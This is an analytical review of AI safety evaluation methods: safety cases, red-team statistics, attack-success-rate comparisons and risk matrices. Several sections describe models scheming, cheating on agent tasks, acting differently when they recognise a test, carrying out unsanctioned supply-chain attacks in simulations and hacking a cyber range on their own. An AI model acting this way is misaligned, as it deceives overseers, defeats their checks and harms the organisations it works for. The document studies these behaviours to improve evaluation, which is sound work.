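Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed it slightly to see whether the answer remained sensible. They found counterexamples for nine. They could not test the other three this way because they had no suitable worked example to start from.

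In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence that each is under control is fairly good. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method scores support for the claim that all the hazards are under control at 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless. An engineer would want to investigate before anyone used the system, but the score fell only to 0.77 because the good evidence about the other hazards hid the problem.

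Grouping 19 of the hazards under one heading then lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.08, even though the system and the evidence about it had not changed. A developer using this method could make the same product look acceptable or unacceptable by regrouping the hazards.

Another method uses the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. An analyst who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should not be 86% sure that the system is safe.

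A method that gives absurd answers in unusual cases might still beat unaided judgment on average, as Graydon and Holloway accept. Showing this would take controlled experiments or historical studies, but the inventors of ten of the twelve methods had published no empirical assessment. One of the other two teams had asked 31 master's students to assess short arguments. The method's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' answers differed from their own when they repeated the task. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to tune the method, and those answers were not necessarily right. The other team surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation of its method, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, though none of them had data on whether it did.

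Translating the argument into formal logic would let a computer check it. This can help catch some errors in reasoning, but it can't establish whether the company's 90 test problems resemble real attacks. Graydon (2015) adds that formalization might reduce the benefits of a written argument, because fewer people could read the formal version.

Graydon and Holloway worried that people would trust a precise figure more than it deserved, even if the method behind it was no better than a verbal judgment.

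### Does arguing for safety make people less careful?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases may do harm, even if their cost is ignored, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away the rest. This is the confirmation bias that Heuer hoped to reduce with ACH, except that people writing a safety case are given the conclusion they must reach. Habli and colleagues reject some common criticisms of safety cases but consider this one credible.

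The usual example of a failed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet, which BAE Systems had recently completed when a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in September 2006. The aircraft caught fire soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that careful work on the safety case should have identified the danger. Instead, many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

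The safety case was an opportunity to find a fault that had been in the aircraft for decades, but once it was finished, it gave people a reason to stop looking. Mandel and Tetlock had a similar worry about official procedures in intelligence work. One accident cannot show how often this happens, or whether the Ministry of Defence would have found the fault by another method.

Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent reviewer can argue that the system is unsafe, so that the decision-maker hears both sides. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a method that makes the safety case's own authors look for ways the system may be unsafe, too. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ was supposed to give independent advice on the safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do so properly. A reviewer therefore needs the time and the will to object, as well as formal independence.

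### An outside review of an AI safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model could cause such harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

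Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the model was not safe to use. They soon found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers' best objection was to DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing enormous damage. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty update from a security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had hidden the update, which went through a trusted channel, and the usual checks did not stop it. A misaligned model with access to such a channel might not need much stealth either. The reviewers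 also cited a 2012 software error that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. That example is weaker because the loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm.

The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on tasks like those tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence with probability theory. They found the exercise helpful for their own thinking but the results "not directly useful", and they published verbal ratings because numbers would have been too subjective.

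This is good evidence that independent reviewers can find important gaps in an AI safety case. It is less clear how much their structured method contributed. Each member had first read DeepMind's paper alone and written down any doubts. Between them, these first notes already contained many of the concerns that the team later developed, and the more experienced members had spotted more of them. A few good points from the first reading never made it into the structured analysis, such as the objection that a model might be partly able to scheme. All six had studied the method the week before, which may have helped. Even so, a company that wanted most of the benefit might get it by asking several experienced people to read the case separately. (Bloomfield helped to devise the method, so the team was not a neutral judge of it.)

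The review took about four months of one person's time, which is a lot for companies that release models so often. Some of that time was avoidable, because the team had little contact with DeepMind and had to work out for itself how people might use the model. With closer contact, it could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information.

### AI safety cases since 2024

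Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases for advanced AI in 2024, while conceding that empirical evidence for the method was scarce, although practitioners tended to favour it. Since then, no published study appears to have compared decisions made with and without an AI safety case. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a safety case influenced a decision. DeepMind cited its safety case in the document accompanying Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the company had used it to decide on release or had written it purely as research.

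Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI developers are using the same method as the older industries. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case early in the design, so they can change the design if they find a hazard, and they keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service. Most proposals for AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model. By then, developers can't remove dangerous material from the training data without training the model again. Feakins and colleagues compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in tests, when its safety should come from engineering decisions made throughout its development.

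If AI developers adopt the safety case document without the process behind it, they cannot justify using it by pointing to the record of older industries. This criticism is fair, but it does not show that the traditional process would lead to better decisions about AI. Five years before co-writing the critique, Habli had described the evidence for traditional safety cases as weak.

Feakins and colleagues suggest a different structure. Their example starts from the claim that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe, and considers two hazards, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a model that deceives its developers about its aims. For each hazard, the developer argues separately about its precautions during development, at release and afterwards. This would cover decisions that a release-only case leaves out. So far the example is an illustration based on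 published research, and nobody has tested whether it helps reviewers judge a model more accurately.

Templates like this could make safety cases quicker to write and easier to compare, but they could also spread mistakes. If many developers copied the Security Institute's cyber template, each of their cases would have the same missing argument, and reviewers might come to see the gap as normal. Habli and colleagues found few reports of organisations elsewhere reusing one another's argument patterns, which suggests that such copying may be slow.

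Other researchers propose using language models for part of the review. A large safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and reviewers sometimes have to find the argument before they can assess it. They may then check only the presentation, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automatic review. Viger and colleagues report that in related work on six assurance cases, including the one for CERN, engineers identified a wider range of doubts when a language model suggested some. Viger and colleagues consider this safer than having a model write the argument, because the model may invent evidence that makes a false conclusion look well supported.

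A longer list of doubts could still make a decision worse. If a language model suggests 50 doubts and 45 are trivial, a reviewer with two days for the work may give less attention to the five that matter. When the system under review is also a language model, the model suggesting doubts may miss the same problems that system does, because the two are built on similar technology.

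## What red-team protocols can and cannot establish

Developers often cite red-team results in their safety cases, but how strong that evidence is depends on what they want to prove. A red team that gets a working attack out of a model has proved that the model can produce one. A developer that cites a low attack success rate, or the absence of successful attacks, as evidence of safety is using red teaming as a measurement and has to show that the measurement is valid. Most doubts about red teaming concern this second use.

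### Proving that a failure exists

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. One confirmed case is enough to establish that the model sometimes does this, so AISI did not need a random sample or a comparison group, and OpenAI can start looking for the cause without one.

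AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. That claim needs more support, because it holds only if the simulations gave every model the same opportunities and AISI counted each model's attacks with equal accuracy.

When a red team finds a failure, someone still has to reproduce it and confirm that the output is dangerous, since a model can produce confident-sounding instructions for an attack that would not work. But a red team can find and confirm a failure without a validated protocol, because even a badly designed search can reveal a real fault.

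### What a clean result is worth

A clean result is harder to interpret, because a dangerous model can produce one by luck. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change beliefs about the model. If a developer sends a model *n* test prompts, and each independently has probability *p* of drawing a harmful reply, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

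Now compare a riskier model, with harm rate *p*ᵤ, and a safer one, with harm rate *p*ₛ. Dividing the riskier model's chance of a clean result by the safer model's gives the likelihood ratio:

[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the clean result is no evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly the result favours the safer model.

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If the riskier model gives a harmful reply 0.1% of the time and the safer one 0.05%, their chances of giving no harmful replies on the whole test are 59.4% and 77.1%, and the ratio of the first to the second is 0.77. After seeing such a clean result, a board should lower its probability of having the riskier model from 50% to about 44%. Even if the safer model never gave a harmful reply, the ratio would fall only to 0.59.

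The same test is much more informative about common harms. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the board's estimate should fall from 50% to about 7%. The table shows how many prompts a test must include for a clean result to shift the odds by a given factor, assuming the safer model's rate is half the riskier model's.

| Riskier model's harm rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
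|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The required number of prompts grows roughly tenfold whenever the harm becomes ten times rarer. If a developer runs 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two when the riskier model's rate of harm is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

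The size of the shift the board needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the board starts from even odds, Kaur's rule requires a shift by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts for a 1% harm, which is practical, and 92,097 for a 0.01% harm, which is near the limit of what Kaur considers feasible.

A clean result also puts an upper limit on the harm rate. If the hospital red team's 1,000 attempts had been independent and had all failed, the board could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, outsiders making 1,000 attempts would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

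One failure does not always outweigh a clean result, either. If the riskier model gives harmful replies at a rate of 1%, it should produce about five in 520 prompts, and the safer model between two and three. Exactly one harmful reply therefore favours the safer model by about seven to one. At a rate of 0.1%, it favours the riskier model by only 1.5 to one. These ratios apply when the protocol is measuring how often a model does harm. If it is testing whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one reproduced failure nearly settles the question, while a clean result is very little evidence that it cannot.

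Kaur's calculation shows that a developer who suspects a weapons risk is too rare to test for will need another kind of evidence, because adding a few thousand prompts will not solve the problem. It does not show that any particular weapons risk is that rare, because Kaur had to assume the harm rates. Nobody has good estimates for the rarest and most serious harms.

Assuming that the prompts are independent also makes the test seem more informative than it is. Writers of test sets often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard rough correction counts 520 prompts as about 274 independent ones if they come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. At a 1% harm rate, the clean result would then shift the odds by a factor of about four instead of 14.

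### Why the red team must fail against safe models

Skilled people can do better than a fixed list of prompts because they adapt their attacks. To account for this, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the chances that a whole red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If these are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful campaign gives a ratio of (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or one ninth. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to give as much evidence about a harm with a 0.1% rate.

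If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.1, which is 1. The team's failure was equally unlikely with either kind, so it gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. This can happen when graders count harmless replies as successes. For example, a team that counts any general explanation of how ransomware works as a success will "break" nearly every model, including those that would never write ransomware.

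A clean campaign provides little evidence of safety when a procedure's success rates against unsafe and safe models are close. With rates of 90% and 85%, five clean campaigns shift the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than one clean campaign does with rates of 90% and 10%. All these procedures have the same success rate against unsafe models, so a developer that reports only that rate omits the success rate against safe models, which readers need to judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

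Evaluators should also count a whole campaign as one trial, even when an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply. The hospital team's 1,000 attempts therefore amounted to fewer than 1,000 trials, which makes the 0.3% limit too optimistic. Its twelve specialists would have run about twelve trials if they had worked alone, and perhaps only one if they had shared their notes.

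To find out how often a red team catches unsafe models, a developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams catch them. It is harder to estimate how often a red team correctly clears a safe model, because someone must first establish that the model is safe. Planting a fault in one copy of a model and leaving another clean would help with both estimates, though a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

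### When attack success rates are comparable

Developers and researchers often compare attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. They do not object to red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour.

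In their account, two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and if each estimate is valid. Their example of a comparison that fails the first condition comes from an earlier paper on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The paper reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for an older one. But the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the new method and counted a success if the best one worked. With the older method, they generated one response per request.

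With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing attacks that had different numbers of tries to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. They also sent a model harmful requests without any jailbreak and took 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes answers more varied. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, although the two teams used slightly different graders.

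A rate can therefore change a great deal depending on what counts as an attempt. In figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which include public red-teaming competitions, participants broke a model in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once. The hospital team had one goal and achieved it, so its rate was 3% per attempt and 100% per goal. A board that compared its 3% with another company's rate per goal would misjudge which model was safer.

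Grading errors can also create a difference between models where none exists. Suppose attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and an automated grader classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, it counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes, giving a reported success rate of 46%. For the second, it counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, giving 60%. The second model looks clearly worse, though the only difference is in the kind of mistakes the grader makes. Evaluators rarely publish a grader's error rates separately for each model, but Chouldechova and colleagues want them to.

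Red-team results can mislead when the prompts don't ask for anything clearly harmful. One study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the prompts were about political activities, and a model that answered all ten would have scored badly. Yet Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

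A test can also miss a real difference between models if it uses too few prompts. Kaur estimates that a test with 520 prompts has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Some evaluators avoid part of the problem by testing every model in the same way. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models this way and measured how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A dollar figure is easier for a board to interpret than a percentage of attempts, but for the two models that did not break, the value of the result depends on how good the attackers were.

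### What Gray Swan's cheating rates can support

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its tracker in early December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These are not attack success rates, because nobody attacks the model in this test, but comparing them raises the same questions.

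The test meets some of the requirements well. Gray Swan scores all 20 models on the same 25 scenarios, and it keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train their models on them. But this also means outsiders cannot judge whether each scenario is a fair test of cheating, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with the 160 prompts.

The published rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets the same 4% score as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The first model has a specific fault that its developer could probably find, while the second has a general tendency that could appear anywhere. The first model's score would have been zero if Gray Swan had left that one scenario out.

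Gray Swan runs each variant five times, but repetition cannot fully make up for having only 25 scenarios. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% lies just outside that range but is also uncertain, so the order of those two models could be due to chance, although the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for chance to explain.

Evaluators also have to recognise cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI graders can both be unreliable, and instead builds shortcuts into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes them. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cyber tests and checked it against cases that people had found. The monitor could still miss some cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm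 every case its tool found, which removes false alarms but does not recover missed cases. NIST also warns against reading the figures as absolute claims about any model.

*最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese-language report by 茄子 (2026), lists the rates at which AISI found five models trying to cheat. GPT-5.4 tried in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%), a difference that could easily arise by chance. Comparing GPT-5.4's 14.1% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% does not show that OpenAI's models have become 18 times more honest, because AISI and Gray Swan used different tasks, rules and detection methods.

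The most important assumption is that the test predicts how a model will behave outside it. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse trouble when the stakes are higher. This view has some support. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. But that finding concerns the effects of training, and does not establish that the model ranked fifth on 25 small tasks will behave better in a hospital or a bank than the model ranked tenth. A low rate on one test also does not guarantee a low rate on another. Google's newest models did worse on cheating than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

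### Lessons from drug trials

Medicine has had to deal with both small samples and tests on the wrong population. Early drug approvals sometimes treated the absence of bad reactions in a small trial as evidence of safety. Kaur explains that after disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept using trials but came to require that they be large enough to detect the effect in question, with the plan registered in advance. Kaur wants AI developers likewise to state beforehand which harms they are testing for and how rare a harm the test could detect.

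A trial can miss harm to people it leaves out, however many others it includes. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, recalls that from 1977 to 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration kept most women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

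Gaikwad argues that red teaming has a similar coverage gap, between the harms and users included in a test of a model and those involved in its actual use. To look for such a gap, he gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 75 harmful requests from a standard English test set, both in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 of its 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe.

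The experiment is small. Software did the translation and graded the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Gaikwad's statistical test gives a *p*-value of .0013, but it treats the 375 replies as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests. Finding no unsafe replies among the 75 in English is also compatible with a harm rate of nearly 4%. Still, at least five replies were unsafe in each of the five other languages, and an evaluator who had tested only in English would have reported none.

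Some researchers think human red-teamers are becoming unnecessary because automated red teaming now finds more faults than people do on several standard tests. Gaikwad replies that automation searches a given list of harms more thoroughly but seldom finds harms missing from it. He wants evaluators from more countries and backgrounds, who might recognise a slang term or a political reference that the developers would miss. Developers could also learn about such harms from incidents after release, but incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. A developer could measure whether a more varied team finds enough additional harms to justify its cost.

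The comparison with medicine is limited because people who misuse AI look for weaknesses that the test missed, whereas patients in a trial do not look for ways to make the drug hurt them. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A test may be recognizable because its prompt resembles a known test question or because its simulated company has implausibly tidy files.

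Suppose a model gives harmful replies 1% of the time in real use, but recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and never replies harmfully to those. Its harm rate in the test is then 0.1%. Over 520 prompts, it has a 59% chance of giving no harmful replies, compared with 0.5% if it recognised none of the prompts. If it recognises every prompt, adding more will not reveal the harmful behaviour.

Positive controls become less useful as well. A red team might break a deliberately unsafe model in nine campaigns out of ten because the model doesn't try to hide anything. That success rate would overstate the team's chance of catching a model that does. Asking the model doesn't reliably solve this, since AISI found that models did not always admit to cheating when asked, and that reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case.

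Simulations can also overstate how often a model misbehaves, because a model that infers that nothing in a simulation is real might do things it would not do to a real company's systems. GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks happened in simulations, so they are good evidence that the model can behave this way but weaker evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere.

### A hard network and a head start

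AISI's tests of hacking ability show that a striking result can be far from establishing a claim about the real world. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which people or AI models practise attacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, that imitates a well-secured company network. Its designers did not deliberately plant any way in, so a model had to find one they had overlooked.

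GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

This is strong evidence that a current model can carry out a long and original attack. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI used as a control, failed every run, so the range also separates models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the setup error alone cannot explain the newer model's success.

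The result is much less informative about how often the model would succeed against real companies. Even for this one network, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. AISI ran all 12 tests on the same network, so they provide little evidence about company networks in general. Its ranges also have no defenders who respond to an attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. A method that sets off alarms might work every time in the range but get an intruder removed from a real network within minutes.

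Only repeating the test with the error corrected would show how much the head start mattered. Errors that help the attacker weaken a finding of danger. But if GPT-6.2 Astra had failed all 12 runs despite the extra access, that would have been stronger evidence of safety than the same result in a correct setup.

Switching off the safeguards was a deliberate and sensible choice for measuring the model's ability. A government can use the results to judge what might happen if criminals stole the model or bypassed its safeguards. A hospital that wants to know whether an ordinary subscriber could use the model to break into its network needs a test with the safeguards on.

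### From red-team reports to decisions

Readers of the Zero Energy results had to judge the risk from them. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. That seems a reasonable precaution. But an executive who read only the headline might conclude that anyone can now break into any company in five hours, while one who read only about the setup error might dismiss the test altogether.

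Developers' reports often leave out information that a careful reader needs. Kaur reviewed nine public documents and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, recorded a response more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had collected five responses to each prompt. The rate per response could therefore be anywhere from 0.2%, if each of the four prompts produced one such response, to 1.2%, if all five responses were that harmful. This uncertainty matters for predicting harm after release because users receive individual responses.

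Kaur proposes a standard form on which developers would state the number of independent trials, the red team's success rate against a positive control, and the strongest claim that the result supports. The form would fix several measurement problems, and developers already have much of the information. But it might not help executives estimate risks more accurately, since they could skip the likelihood ratio and remember the words "no harmful outputs".

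Researchers have validated parts of some red-team measurements by checking graders against human judgments, planting shortcuts that software can detect, and using control models to confirm that a test separates weak attackers from strong ones. No published study appears to have compared the risk estimates of people who read a red-team report with those of people who did not. The Belfer Center team's count of companies' documented responses comes closest, but a company can respond to a finding and still misjudge the remaining risk.

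## Risk matrices and risk ratings

Before a red team's findings reach a board, someone often turns them into a rating. In the hospital example, risk staff chose "unlikely" and "high", which is "moderate" on the company's matrix. Cox noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt risk matrices, for uses from terrorism analysis to highway construction. Hardly anyone had rigorously tested whether the matrices improved decisions. Cox used mathematics to answer the narrower question of whether a matrix puts risks in the right order.

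### How a grid can misorder risks

The usual standard for ranking risks is expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, and a grid splits each at 0.5. The grid rates a risk as high if both numbers are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | Medium |
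| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | High |

A company that follows the ratings will deal with B first, although A's expected loss is about 40% larger. B is rated higher because it is just above both lines, while A is far above one but slightly below the other. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of the same reversal, in which a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

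How often a risk matrix gives two risks the same rating or puts them in the wrong order depends on the risks. If they are spread evenly over the matrix, and likelihood is unrelated to severity, three pairs in eight get the same rating. The matrix puts about 8% of the other pairs in the wrong order, which might be acceptable for a quick first sort.

Cox showed that the errors can be far worse when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe harms are less likely. Suppose the likelihood and severity of every risk on a list add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 gets a low rating and has an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.70 and severity 0.05 gets a medium rating, but its expected loss is only 0.035. Every low risk on this list has an expected loss above 0.125, and every medium risk is below that. Anyone who used the grid to decide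 whether a low or a medium risk on the list was larger would therefore always be wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin.

AI risks may well follow this pattern, since chatbots make minor mistakes constantly while catastrophes, if they happen at all, are rare. (Cox was not writing about AI, so this is an inference.)

Another problem is that wide categories hide large differences between risks. If the hospital company's "unlikely" covers probabilities from 1% to 20%, and "high" covers damage from €1 million to €100 million, expected losses in that one cell range from €10,000 to €20 million. The board would see "moderate" for both extremes, though one is 2,000 times the other.

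Cox also proved a theorem about the conditions a matrix must meet for its ratings to agree with expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains it for project managers. At a minimum, every risk in the top category (red) must be larger than every risk in the bottom category (green). The lowest likelihood category normally starts at zero, so even its cell for catastrophic harm contains some risks with an expected loss close to zero. Those risks are smaller than some of the green ones, so the cell can't be red.

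A designer who obeys the requirement can therefore never colour "very unlikely and catastrophic" red, the top rating, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Many of the AI risks that worry people most would fall in that cell. The way to avoid this is to give the lowest likelihood category a floor, such as one in a million, but then staff must be able to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

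### Rankings that depend on the design

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, 2014) reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry, which promoted matrices as a best practice without discussing alternatives. It showed that a matrix's ranking of risks depends on arbitrary choices by its designer, such as where one category ends and the next begins, or whether 5 stands for the worst outcome or the mildest.

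For example, suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and multiplies the scores. Trivial leaks that are almost certain to happen score 5 × 1 = 5. An unlikely fire of moderate severity scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the fire ranks first. If the company numbers the same categories in the other direction, with 1 the worst, the leaks score 1 × 5 = 5 and the fire scores 4 × 3 = 12. Low scores are now the urgent ones, so the leaks rank first. The ranking reverses because the numbers only put the categories in order, and multiplying them treats them as quantities.

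Thomas and his colleagues concluded that such faults are inherent in risk matrices and recommended formal decision analysis instead. Their demonstrations, like Cox's proofs, concern the matrix itself, but its users may notice that a ranking looks wrong and overrule it.

### What people understand from a matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve Their Use* (2022), by Holly Sutherland and colleagues, reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. Some participants received information about risks as text, and others saw it in matrices of various designs. The researchers then tested how well people understood the risks and asked which ones they would reduce.

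Matrices were not always better than text. Labelling the categories to show how steeply the scale rose was the design change with the clearest benefit. If each category covers events ten times as likely as those in the category below, events in the fourth are 1,000 times as likely as those in the first, and the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 don't show this. The evidence was weaker for increasing the size of the cells along with the scale, and for printing details on the axes instead of in a separate key.

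A better matrix helped participants understand the risks, but none of these changes affected their preference for reducing a risk's impact over reducing its likelihood. The experiments are still the closest thing to outcome validation for matrices, because they compared people who used a matrix with people who read plain text. However, the researchers had already placed the risks on the matrix, so the experiments can't show whether filling one in helps a company's staff judge a risk.

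### Matrices as an aid to discussion

Many practitioners think the critics have misunderstood what a matrix is for. Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, values matrices because they prompt robust discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also credits them with keeping workshops on track, making priorities more consistent and directing attention to the highest risks. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Replying to Cox and others, he compares studying a poorly defined matrix in isolation to finding the lethal dose of a drug in a laboratory, which reveals little about how people use the drug.

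He is right that how people use a matrix matters as much as its mathematics. But if discussion is the main benefit, a team could get it by listing the risks and debating each one, without a matrix. A matrix may also bring greater consistency, which would be easy to check. However, Cox's results undermine the claim that it directs attention to the highest risks.

The defence works better for screening, in which a company uses the matrix only to set aside risks that are too small to study. No low risk on the two-by-two grid can have an expected loss above 0.25. If the company can accept a loss of that size, it can safely ignore anything in the low cell, even if the grid ranks the remaining risks badly. It loses this protection if it also sets aside a cell in the most severe category, because that category usually has no upper limit on losses.

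Companies sometimes use risk matrices for more than discussion or screening. The hospital company's rules permit release when the rating is "moderate", so the rating partly determines the decision.

### Ratings in words

AI developers often publish a verbal rating without a grid. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used "High" and "Critical" for levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic rates the risk itself, after taking its safeguards into account. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave ratings for four threats:

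- A model sabotaging an organisation that uses it: "very low but not negligible".
- Automated research that speeds up technical progress dangerously: "very low".
- Help with known chemical or biological weapons: "very low but not negligible".
- Help with new chemical or biological weapons: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

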